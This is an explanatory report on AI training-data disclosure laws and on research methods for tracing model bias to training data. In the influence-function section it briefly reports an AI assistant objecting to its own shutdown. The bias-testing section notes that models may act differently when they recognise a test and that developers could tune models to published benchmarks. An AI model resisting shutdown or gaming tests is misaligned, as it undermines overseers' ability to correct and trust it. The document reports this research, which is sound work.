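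The vagueness claim is about how much detail a disclosure needs, which the law does not specify. OpenAI's disclosure addresses all twelve topics without naming a dataset, and California has not yet made clear whether it wants more than that. If the state accepts such a disclosure, xAI has little reason to fear for its secrets, but consumers learn very little, which weakens the state's main justification for the law. If it demands more detail, consumers gain more, but xAI's objections carry more weight.

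#### The rulings so far

In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a test between the strictest and the most lenient. He wrote that xAI had not shown it was likely to win because it had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling concerned only temporary relief and left the constitutional questions open.

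xAI appealed. It argued that the judge had himself found "consumer curiosity" to be an insufficient reason for the law and had then speculated that California might later prove a better one, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by November 28, and the law remains in force in the meantime.

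According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the judges apply strict scrutiny to AB 2013 and find that it fails. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten other AI transparency laws less.

### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Finding a good data mixture takes a lot of work. The Olmo team trained many tiny models to choose the proportions of its sources, and a rival that obtained a commercial developer's recipe could skip that work. xAI's argument about datasets is also plausible for rare or specially commissioned text, but it is weaker for sources such as Common Crawl, which every competitor already knows about. The argument does not easily justify answers as general as "publicly available data".

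Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. *The New York Times* has sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. A developer that names its sources gives other publishers a reason to look for their own work. Even a company that expects to win such cases has to pay to defend them. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California's lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

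Some proposals may also be unworkable. California's AB 412, a separate bill, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often does not exist and that developers could not realistically obtain it. The objection is strong because web pages rarely come with reliable records of who owns each text and image. But it does not apply to corpus statistics, which a developer can compute without knowing who owns the works.

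Disclosure could also create a security risk. If a developer published exactly which sites it trusted and how heavily it weighted them, propagandists would know where to plant text.

None of these reasons justifies withholding every measurement that would help to predict bias. A developer could publish the share of documents in each dialect, the rate at which its filters remove documents in each dialect, and the balance of opinion on a set of political issues. These figures would not enable a copyright holder to find a particular work or a rival to buy a dataset. They would reveal something about the mixture, since a breakdown by topic or language shows where a developer put its effort, but the developer could limit this by publishing rounded figures and giving exact ones to an auditor. Such figures would fit in the European form's optional boxes for extra information, most of which OpenAI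 filled in with "N/A".

### Why copyright rules miss most biases

A copyright holder mainly needs to know whether a particular work is in the corpus. A bias usually depends on how often a kind of text appears and how that text portrays people, so a complete list of works would still omit much of the information needed to assess bias. Two models could have identical lists even if one was trained on nine parts forum posts to one part news and the other on the reverse.

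Enforcing copyright and studying bias also require detail about different sources. The European Commission requires little detail about licensed data because the copyright holders signed the contracts and already know their work is being used. Readers interested in bias don't know what those contracts cover, and a licensed newspaper archive can still be politically slanted. Old public domain books raise few copyright problems but can contain many outdated stereotypes.

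The next table compares what a reader trying to predict a given bias could learn from the disclosures each law requires and from the full corpus.

| Bias | EU template | AB 2013 | Full corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political stance | The crawled domains, if the developer lists them | Sources or owners, which developers have described only broadly | Counts of documents on each side of an issue |
| Occupational stereotypes | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Which words appear near each occupation |
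| Dialect prejudice | Demographic features, if readily available | Nothing specific | How much dialect text there is and how it portrays speakers |
| Favorable answers about a government | Languages and crawled domains | Nothing specific | Passages that match state media |
| Habits learned from other chatbots | Names of some models that wrote synthetic text | Whether the developer used synthetic data | The synthetic text itself, if labeled |

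The EU template could give useful clues about three of the five if developers completed it fully. AB 2013 could offer more than it does now if California required developers to name specific datasets. Neither would help much with stereotypes, because models trained on quite different web corpora had similar stereotype profiles.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

Companies differ widely in how much they disclose beyond what the law requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for openness about how they build their models and what happens after release. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was one of the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

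The fall from 58 to 40 is not a reliable measure of how much more secretive each company became, because the researchers had changed the indicators, adding some about how companies acquire data, and had included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The gap between IBM and xAI is more informative, since both faced the same questions in the same year. It shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do, though IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value documentation more than ordinary chatbot users do.

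The index's data indicators include crawling, licensed and synthetic sources, processing methods, and the makeup of the data by language and subject. Information about that makeup could help a reader more than most of California's twelve topics. But a company earns points for disclosing information about its data regardless of what it reveals, so a high score does not mean that the corpus is balanced or that anyone has measured its biases.

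Developers of fully open models disclose more. The Swiss AI Initiative wrote the best-graded European summary for Apertus and released the code to reconstruct the model's training data. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3's corpus itself. If the institute had only completed the European form, readers would know that the training data included Common Crawl, was mostly in English, and contained between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. They would not know that the Olmo team had repeated some web pages, chosen by a classifier trained partly on chatbot conversations. Releasing the corpus also let Ceron and colleagues compare the numbers of left- and right-leaning documents without relying on the Olmo team to count them.

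## Tracing a bias when the training data are open

When a developer releases its whole corpus, outsiders can try to find out which text produced a particular bias. If an open base model continues "The engineer said that" with "he" nine times out of ten, a researcher could count how often "he" follows that phrase in the corpus, search the corpus for sentences the model generated, estimate which documents influenced the prediction, or retrain the model on altered text. Counting takes a fraction of a second once someone has indexed the corpus. Retraining takes far more computation, but it is the only one of these methods that tests cause directly.

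### Counting and searching

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools for counting and searching and applied them to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. The counting tool divides a corpus among many processors and adds up their results. The search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, so it can find documents with both "engineer" and "she" by selecting those that appear on both lists.

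Counting only distinct documents can be misleading. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, largely because its makers repeated some sources on purpose.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexes 5 trillion tokens with a suffix array so that exact phrases can be counted. A suffix is the part of a text from some point to its end, and a suffix array lists all of a text's suffixes in alphabetical order. For the text "banana", the order is *a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*. Suffixes that start the same way are next to each other, so the number of times "an" occurs is the number of suffixes in the block that starts with "an", which is two. A program finds each end of the block by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 42 halvings for 5 trillion entries.

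The index stores positions instead of the suffixes themselves. Together with the text, it takes 7 bytes per token, so an index of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would need about 42 terabytes. Building one for 1.4 trillion tokens took two days on a single large machine. After that, each count took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index of the raw text that works on machines with little memory. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) offers both fuzzy and exact search over the 1.6-terabyte multilingual corpus used to train the model BLOOM.

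For the engineer, the researcher needs two counts:

$$q(\text{he}) = \frac{c(\text{engineer said that he})}{c(\text{engineer said that})}$$

When the training data are open, a researcher can count how often "he" and "she" follow a phrase such as "the engineer said that". The best next-token predictor would reproduce these frequencies. Suppose the phrase occurs 10,000 times, followed by "he" in 9,000 cases and "she" in 1,000. The researcher should also check what follows "said that" in general. If "he" is four times as common as "she" there, the word "engineer" only raises the odds of "he" from 4:1 to 9:1, and much of the skew is not specific to engineers.

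Counts like these prove that the corpus has a skew and show its size, but not that the model learned the skew from those sentences. They also miss other wordings, such as "Maria, our engineer, told us she". Liu and colleagues predicted each token of human-written text from the longest matching context in a corpus and were right 47 percent of the time, so exact matches often fail to predict what comes next.

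Even when a corpus is open, the counts taken from it may be incomplete. Yahia and colleagues estimated their word associations from samples, which for Pythia meant roughly the first 21 billion tokens of its training. Samples are adequate for common words but unreliable for rare pairs, such as a small ethnic group and an unusual adjective.

### Matching an output to its training text

A search can also start from what the model wrote. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds passages of a model's answer in its training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it covers 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. It works in five steps:

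1. Starting from each position in the answer, the program finds the longest passage that appears word for word in the training data. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones, run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. To rank them, it multiplies together the frequencies of their tokens, so long passages with rare words come first.
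3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges passages that overlap, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

The first step could be very slow, but a suffix array speeds it up. If a text is not in the corpus, the search still ends at the place in the array's alphabetical list where the text would have been. The longest match must be with one of the two entries on either side of that place, so each position in the answer needs only one lookup. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

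If the model writes "The engineer said that he had inspected the suspension cables," OLMoTrace might highlight "inspected the suspension cables" and show a news report about a bridge. It would probably discard "The engineer said that he" because those words are all common. The tool is better for tracing facts and memorable phrases than stereotypes, which people mostly express in ordinary language.

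A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the passage as a cause of the output. The model might have written the same words without that document, and documents with different wording might have influenced it more. The tool also cannot find the training sentences about female engineers that the model did not reproduce.

Small changes in wording can make a tracing tool miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on excerpts of 7 tokens but much worse than a rival method on excerpts longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke up the matching text. Paraphrasing would cause the same problem when tracing a stereotype.

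### Estimating influence

Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each document contributed to an output, whether or not the wording matches. Its best-known tool is the influence function, which comes from statistics. Imagine giving one training document $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and training the model again. The influence of $z$ on a behavior $f$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as that weight increases from zero:

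$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = \left.\frac{d f(\theta^*(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the trained parameters and $L(z,\theta^*)$ the model's loss on the document. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows the direction in which training on the document shifts the parameters. The Hessian $H$ describes how steeply the average loss rises around $\theta^*$, so its inverse accounts for how much the rest of the data limits that shift. The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much the behavior depends on each parameter. Everything on the right can be computed from the trained model without retraining it.

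The toy corpus of 100 sentences, 90 with "he" and 10 with "she", provides a simple test of the influence formula. The model has one parameter, the probability $p$ of "he", and $f$ is $p$. At $p = 0.9$, the Hessian is $0.9/p^2 + 0.1/(1-p)^2 \approx 11.1$. For a sentence with "she", the loss is $-\ln(1-p)$ and its gradient is $1/(1-p) = 10$. The influence is therefore $-10/11.1 = -0.9$. An added sentence has a weight of 1/100, so the formula predicts that adding one with "she" will lower $p$ from 0.900 to 0.891. Retraining on all 101 sentences gives $p = 90/101$, which also rounds to 0.891.

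Another sentence with "he" would raise $p$ by only 0.001. A rare counterexample can therefore have much more influence than another example of a common pattern.

The estimates are less accurate for large groups of documents. If the researcher removed 50 of the sentences with "he", the sum of their influences would predict a fall to 0.85, but the true value would be 40/50, or 0.80. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that summed document scores do not equal the effect of the group. This matters for stereotypes, which probably depend on very many documents.

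#### Approximations for large models

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters by simplifying it in several ways:

- They replaced $H$ with a related matrix, $G + \lambda I$, which is easier to invert and does not require the model to have reached a unique best solution. The result describes a small adjustment to the finished model, which may differ from the effect of training it again from the start.
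- They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from much smaller ones.
- They left out the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. In a tiny model tested in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), this lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.
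- They searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some of the most influential text.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many passages, and that larger models drew on more abstract similarities. In one answer they examined, an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the passages that most influenced this answer merely shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a story in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay.

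A passage had significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. If this holds for pronouns, "The engineer lost his keys" could teach the model to write "he" after "engineer", while "He became an engineer" would have little effect. The word-association scores that Yahia and colleagues used count both orders equally, so they could overstate how much of the corpus supports the stereotype.

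#### Influence over a whole corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter model back to its training data, searching all 365 million passages of C4. They compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, which still produced an index of 87 terabytes. They compared their method with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, on about 5,400 facts.

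For 84.5 percent of the facts, BM25's top ten passages included one that stated the fact, compared with 51.5 percent for the influence method. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, passages from the influence method raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for those from BM25.

Many of the influential passages supported a guess rather than stating the answer. When the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may fall back on associations between names and nationalities when it has no information about the person. Stereotypes work the same way, and someone who searched the training data only for explicit statements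 of a stereotype would miss this kind of evidence.

#### Tests on toxic language

Toxic language is easier to test for than stereotypes because classifiers can recognize it. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a billion tokens, used influence functions to find the documents that made it toxic, and retrained it without them. Removing the top 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Removing half of the corpus reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

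The high-scoring documents were often harmless text with punctuation and words like "the", which affect almost any output. The researchers therefore subtracted each document's influence on harmless text and scored single tokens instead of whole documents. They penalized the model for predicting the worst 2 percent of tokens, and toxicity fell by up to a factor of ten. The engineer would similarly subtract each document's influence on "The person said that he", to separate the stereotype from a general preference for "he".

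This success is only indirect evidence that the scores identified the cause, since penalizing toxic words might work however one found them. Matlin and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't show whether the method beats a classifier that needs little compute, once the method's own compute is counted. With a model of 1 billion parameters, scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, so scoring Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would take about 860,000 hours. A smaller model and some shortcuts cut the time per billion tokens to 7.5 hours, or about 44,000 hours for the full corpus.

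*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with classifiers. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations used for fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best classifier scored 0.83 at finding them and the best gradient-based attribution method scored 0.70. When the harmless data also included polite refusals of toxic requests, the classifier still scored 0.82, but the attribution method fell to 0.52 because it confused the refusals with the unsafe text. It might also confuse an article that criticizes a stereotype with one that endorses it, although this test did not include stereotypes.

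#### Different methods name different documents

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods used shared words, general measures of similar meaning, the model's internal activity or its gradients. The study tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods were of the same type, compared with 50 percent by chance.

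An auditor and a developer could therefore use different respectable methods and blame different documents for the same bias. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Their results cover only fine-tuning data, but nothing suggests that the methods would agree better on a far larger pretraining corpus. Attribution is best used to find candidate documents, which the researcher then tests by changing the data.

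### Retraining with one change

Few researchers can afford to train many models, so they often rely on suites of models that someone else trained and released. Three of these suites provided much of the evidence in Yahia and colleagues' study:

| Suite | What varies | What stays fixed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Model size, and the point in training | The corpus | When a bias appears |
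| PolyPythias | The random seed | Size, corpus and settings | How much a bias varies by chance |
| DataDecide | The data recipe | Size and settings | Whether different data change a bias |

Even in DataDecide's comparisons, a difference in bias could come from the text the developers removed or from the text that replaced it. A model trained without Reddit is trained on as many tokens as the others, with other text in Reddit's place. Matlin and colleagues distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the mixture, and note that evidence about the effect of one does not establish the effects of the others.

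No recipe in the suite isolates sentences about engineers, so the researcher would need new training runs. The researcher could change "he" to "she" in 4,000 of the 9,000 sentences with "he", so that the phrase appears equally often with each pronoun, and leave the rest of the corpus unchanged. If the model's preference for "he" then fell from 90 percent to about 50, those sentences caused the bias. If it fell only to 80, most of the bias came from elsewhere, perhaps from sentences about mechanics and pilots.

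#### Cost and chance

The cost of training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. At the rate Tice and colleagues paid, a run like those in DataDecide, with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, would cost about $900. Repeating the pretraining of the smaller Olmo 3 model would cost about $380,000.

One training run per corpus is rarely enough. If scores vary between seeds as much as the PolyPythias models' CrowS-Pairs scores did, two single runs would have to differ by more than 3 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. An 80 percent chance of detecting a real 2-point difference would require about six runs on each corpus, or roughly $11,000 in total for small models. Checking many attributions also takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports that retraining to validate its attributions took about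 5,700 GPU-hours.

Starting from a late checkpoint and changing only the last part of training takes less compute. But text used late in training can have an unusually large effect, as the documents about AI did, so this shortcut may exaggerate the importance of the altered sentences.

#### Whether small models predict large ones

Some results also hold for larger models. Coalson and colleagues used a model with 160 million parameters to choose which tokens to penalize, and penalizing those tokens reduced toxicity in models with up to 1 billion parameters. The early rise in bias that Yahia and colleagues saw in the smallest OLMo 2 model also appeared in the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

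Other results are less encouraging. The passages that influenced Grosse and colleagues' 810-million-parameter model had little in common with those that influenced the 52-billion-parameter one. The documents about AI also had smaller effects on OpenAI's larger model, though OpenAI trained it differently. Small models are probably a reasonable guide to simple word associations, such as between "engineer" and "he", but they are a poorer guide to biases that depend on the theme of a text and to the size of any effect.

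### When the methods disagree

The four methods measure different things, so they can give conflicting answers about the engineer without any of them being wrong. These are some of the conflicts that a researcher might run into:

| Finding | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| The corpus favors "he" after "engineer said that", but balancing those sentences barely changes the model | The model generalizes from similar jobs or from a general preference for "he" |
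| The phrase is balanced in the corpus, but the model prefers "he" | The association comes from other wordings, which the search missed |
| OLMoTrace finds the model's exact sentence, but the estimated influence of that document is close to zero | Thousands of other documents support the same continuation |
| Attribution points to a few biographies of male engineers, but retraining without them changes nothing | The estimate is wrong, or other documents teach the same association |
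| Balancing the corpus removes the bias from the base model, but the chatbot made from it still prefers "he" | Post-training introduced the bias again |

The retraining result should count for most in deciding what caused the bias, provided the researcher used enough seeds, but it applies only to the change the researcher made. If balancing the sentences about engineers has no effect, the bias may still come from the corpus as a whole, and the next experiment would have to change the pronouns for every occupation at once.

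## Looking for a bias when the training data are secret

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots do not release their training data, so outsiders cannot count words in the corpus or retrain the model on an altered version. They can still test the finished model and sometimes infer something about its data. These methods often show that a bias exists, but they seldom show whether pretraining or post-training caused it.

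| What the outsider has | Main methods | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Paired prompts, association tests, comparison of languages and developers | Whether the model has a bias on a given test |
| Token probabilities | Sentence probabilities, dataset-membership tests | Associations that may not appear in answers, and weak evidence that a text was in the data |
| The tokenizer | Inference from its list of merges | Rough shares of languages and code |
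| Weights of the aligned model | Probes and changes to internal activity | How the model represents and uses information about a group |
| Weights of the base model as well | The same test before and after post-training | Whether post-training changed the bias |

External researchers often have only the first kind of access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), while a developer's own staff may have every kind.

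### Changing one detail of a prompt

The simplest test compares a model's responses to prompts that differ in one cue. Matched-guise probing, for example, varies the dialect. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) varied the job of the person posting a claim. They turned 800 fact-checked political claims into social media posts, each attributed to a line cook or warehouse lead in some versions and to an accountant or executive in others. Seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, judged whether the claims were false.

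None of the models doubted people in lower-status jobs more than those in higher-status jobs. One, Claude Haiku 4.5, was slightly more lenient toward people in lower-status jobs, by 0.62 points on a 100-point scale.

A result like this is informative only if the test could have detected a bias. To check this, the researchers gave some posters a record of two earlier false posts, and every model's responses became more suspicious of those posters. But when the models could answer only "true" or "false", the record barely changed three models' verdicts, so a test that used only these verdicts could easily have missed a small bias.

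The researchers had no base versions of these seven models, so they could not attribute the results to any stage of training. The models may never have had this bias, or post-training may have removed it.

### Implicit-association tests

In psychology's Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. If someone is faster when "Black" shares a key with unpleasant words, psychologists infer that the person associates the two. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test for chatbots by using word choices instead of reaction times. The chatbot receives a shuffled list of words and must write one of two group labels after each.

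Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are the labels, and that $X_a$ and $X_b$ are the words that stereotypes link to each. If $N(a,X_a)$ is the number of words from $X_a$ that the model labels $a$, the score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)} + \frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)} - 1$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. In one answer, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects evenly between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it labeled "girl" were humanities, and five of the seven it labeled "boy" were sciences. The score for this answer is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

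The study used 33,600 different prompts to test eight aligned models from 2023 and 2024 for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed a bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black". Yet on 98 percent of the ambiguous questions in BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias, GPT-4 had correctly answered that there was not enough information.

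In a second test, the models had to make decisions. In one prompt, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The models again showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though it was weaker than in the word test. The bias also depended on comparing two people. When GPT-4 considered one person at a time, it said in 91 percent of cases that a female student should study science.

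#### What the score means

GPT-4's word associations helped predict its decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high at a word-association score of 1 as at a score of 0. But for this analysis GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word choices may have influenced the decision that followed.

In the word test, a model might also pair "wedding" with Julia because it recognizes the stereotype and infers that the user wants the words sorted that way. Psychologists disagree about what the human version measures, too. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view that implicit bias reflects statistical regularities in a person's environment. Simple models of word meaning, built only from data on which words occur together, show similar associations. If that view is right, the test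 is better evidence about patterns in the training text than about how a model will treat people.

Even so, it cannot show that pretraining alone produced the score. Bai and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have amplified the bias when the model chooses between two people, because raters also compare two answers at a time.

### How wording changes the result

*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a blog post about an earlier version of this research, points out that there is no agreed way to sample prompts for such tests. With so many possible prompts, a researcher can easily find some that produce a large effect.

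*BiAxisBias* (2026) put the same questions to eight models in five equivalent wordings. In 17.1 percent of cases, the model's choice changed at least once. Some of these changes were due to chance. In a matched comparison, 10.5 percent of choices changed across three different wordings, but 6.3 percent changed even when one wording was repeated three times. A single model's overall bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points between wordings.

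Rewording usually changes the size of a bias more than its direction. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version of BBQ for Bangladesh, all the scores on ambiguous questions leaned toward the stereotype under every wording. But in Bangla, Qwen3-8B went from the least biased of three models with one wording to the most biased with another, although a change in the software that ran the model may have contributed.

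A developer could also train a model to do well on a published test. To check for this, *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reworded its own test, in which models rate places on subjective qualities such as how intelligent the residents are. It found no sign that GPT-6 Luna or another closed model was less biased with the original wording. GPT-6 Luna's bias score was near zero because it rated almost every place close to 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.9. But places with higher infant mortality still tended to get slightly lower intelligence ratings, except when the scale was reversed.

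Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or to testing. Scores from prompts that look like tests could therefore understate the bias in ordinary use.

### Comparing languages and developers

Waight and colleagues looked for the influence of state media by comparing models' responses in different languages. They found that models were more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

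*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), the largest comparison of this kind, found a different pattern. The researchers wrote sentences that already contained the evidence for a judgment, such as one in which a country's funding claims collapse when its partners try to verify them. They swapped the names of countries, companies and politicians and measured how the models' judgments changed. They collected 1.9 billion data points across 16 models with public weights, three languages and four prompt styles.

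The models generally favored Western countries and left-wing politicians when prompted in English, Russian or Chinese. The biases were larger in English, averaging 0.203 in size, than in Russian (0.088) or Chinese (0.085). Chinese and Russian names did worse in their own languages than in English.

This does not refute the evidence about state media. Waight and colleagues asked models openly about governments, while Elbouanani and colleagues had models classify sentences about many kinds of subjects. A model could learn a flattering description of a government from Chinese text and still link Chinese company names with risk. Translation may also explain some of the differences between languages.

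Comparing developers can help separate the effect of a language from the effect of a company's choices. Lim and Röttger, in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compare American and Chinese models in English and Chinese. But a Chinese company's models differ from an American company's in pretraining and post-training, and filters outside the model can change the answers too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, lists the mix of training text, censorship in the service that delivers the answers, and official standards for place names among the possible causes, and each of these could produce the same answer.

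### Testing the base model and the aligned model

When a developer releases both versions of a model, an auditor can give them the same prompts and see what changed. Two studies from 2026 did this for political bias and reached opposite conclusions.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) had seven pairs of base and chat models choose between countries in paired scenarios. After post-training, the models from six of the seven developers had shifted toward the developer's own country or region. France's Mistral became pro-French only when the prompts were in French. Bladon and Bent concluded that geopolitical bias originates in post-training.

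In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Across ten models and 37 languages, texts by far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than those by social democrats. Because the results for base and instruction-tuned models were highly correlated, Lerner and Yvon concluded that the bias comes from pretraining.

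Both results can be true, because one test measures how well a model predicts a party's texts and the other measures which of two countries it chooses. Pretraining directly rewards good prediction, and the experiments on stereotypes also found that post-training changed sentence probabilities very little. A choice between two countries is closer to the kind of answer that post-training shapes. However, base models are often bad at answering direct questions, so the country test can exaggerate the change after post-training. The prediction test also has a weakness, since a party's texts may be hard to predict because of their style or subject rather than because the model disfavors the party.

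#### Same base model, different post-training

AlDahoul and Zaki isolated the effect of post-training by comparing two models built from the same Llama 3.1 70B base, one post-trained by Meta and the other by the Allen Institute for AI. In Meta's version, the effect of a poster's job hardly changed. The Allen Institute's version, Tülu 3, came to doubt people in lower-status jobs more, by roughly 0.8 percentage points. OLMo 2 32B, which has a different base but similar post-training data, showed the same change. This is strong evidence that the post-training recipe caused the change, though the effect is small.

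They also found that post-training can change how a model responds to details that should not matter, such as a poster's favorite color. For one such detail, the change was as large as the effect of the job. An auditor who compares base and aligned models should therefore include irrelevant details to see how large a change must be to be meaningful. Five of the 11 models they tested also failed basic checks, such as distinguishing true claims from false ones, and some of those models still produced plausible-looking biases.

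With access to OLMo 2's weights, the researchers could examine what had changed inside the model. A probe could identify the poster's job from the internal activity almost perfectly both before and after post-training, so the base model already represented it. The researchers then shifted that activity in the direction that represents lower status. In the base model's later layers, this made "true" more likely, but after supervised fine-tuning it made "false" more likely, so post-training had changed how the model used the information. They confirmed this on 400 new claims, with predictions they had fixed in advance.

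OLMo 2's fine-tuning data are public, but a search of all 866,138 conversations did not identify the examples responsible for the bias. It found no source that paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies.

#### When there is no base model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release base versions of their leading models, so auditors cannot compare the chatbots that most people use with their base models. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) suggests a partial substitute, which is to remove the formatting that marks a conversation. Without it, aligned models described themselves much more like their base models did. But this method requires control over the exact input, which commercial services may not allow, and other biases from post-training might remain. Even a released base model can mislead an auditor if its pretraining data included text written by earlier chatbots.

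### What a tokenizer reveals

Some companies that keep their models secret publish the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so customers can estimate their costs. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with a sample of text split into single bytes (roughly, characters) and merges the most frequent pair of neighbors into a new token. Repeating this tens of thousands of times produces an ordered list of merges.

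Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed that this order reveals the mixture of the text. Suppose that a tokenizer's data contain only English and computer code, and that the auditor has samples of both. These are invented counts per 1,000 characters:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 10 |
| i + n | 20 | 10 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 20 |

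Let $\alpha$ be the share of code. If the tokenizer merged "t" and "h" first, that pair must have been at least as common as a semicolon with a line break:

$$30(1-\alpha) + 10\alpha \;\ge\; 20\alpha$$

Code therefore makes up at most 75 percent of the data. If the semicolon and line break came next, they must have been at least as common as "i" and "n":

$$20\alpha \;\ge\; 20(1-\alpha) + 10\alpha$$

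This puts the share of code at 67 percent or more, so two merges narrow it to between 67 and 75 percent.

The full method has a share $\alpha_i$ for each category of text. If $c^{(t)}_{i,p}$ is how often pair $p$ occurs in the sample of category $i$ just before merge $t$, the pair $m_t$ that the tokenizer merged must satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,c^{(t)}_{i,m_t} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\,c^{(t)}_{i,p} \quad\text{for every other pair } p$$

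The auditor's samples are not the developer's exact text, so some of these conditions will conflict. The method therefore uses a linear program, a standard optimization technique, to find the shares that minimize the total violation of the conditions.

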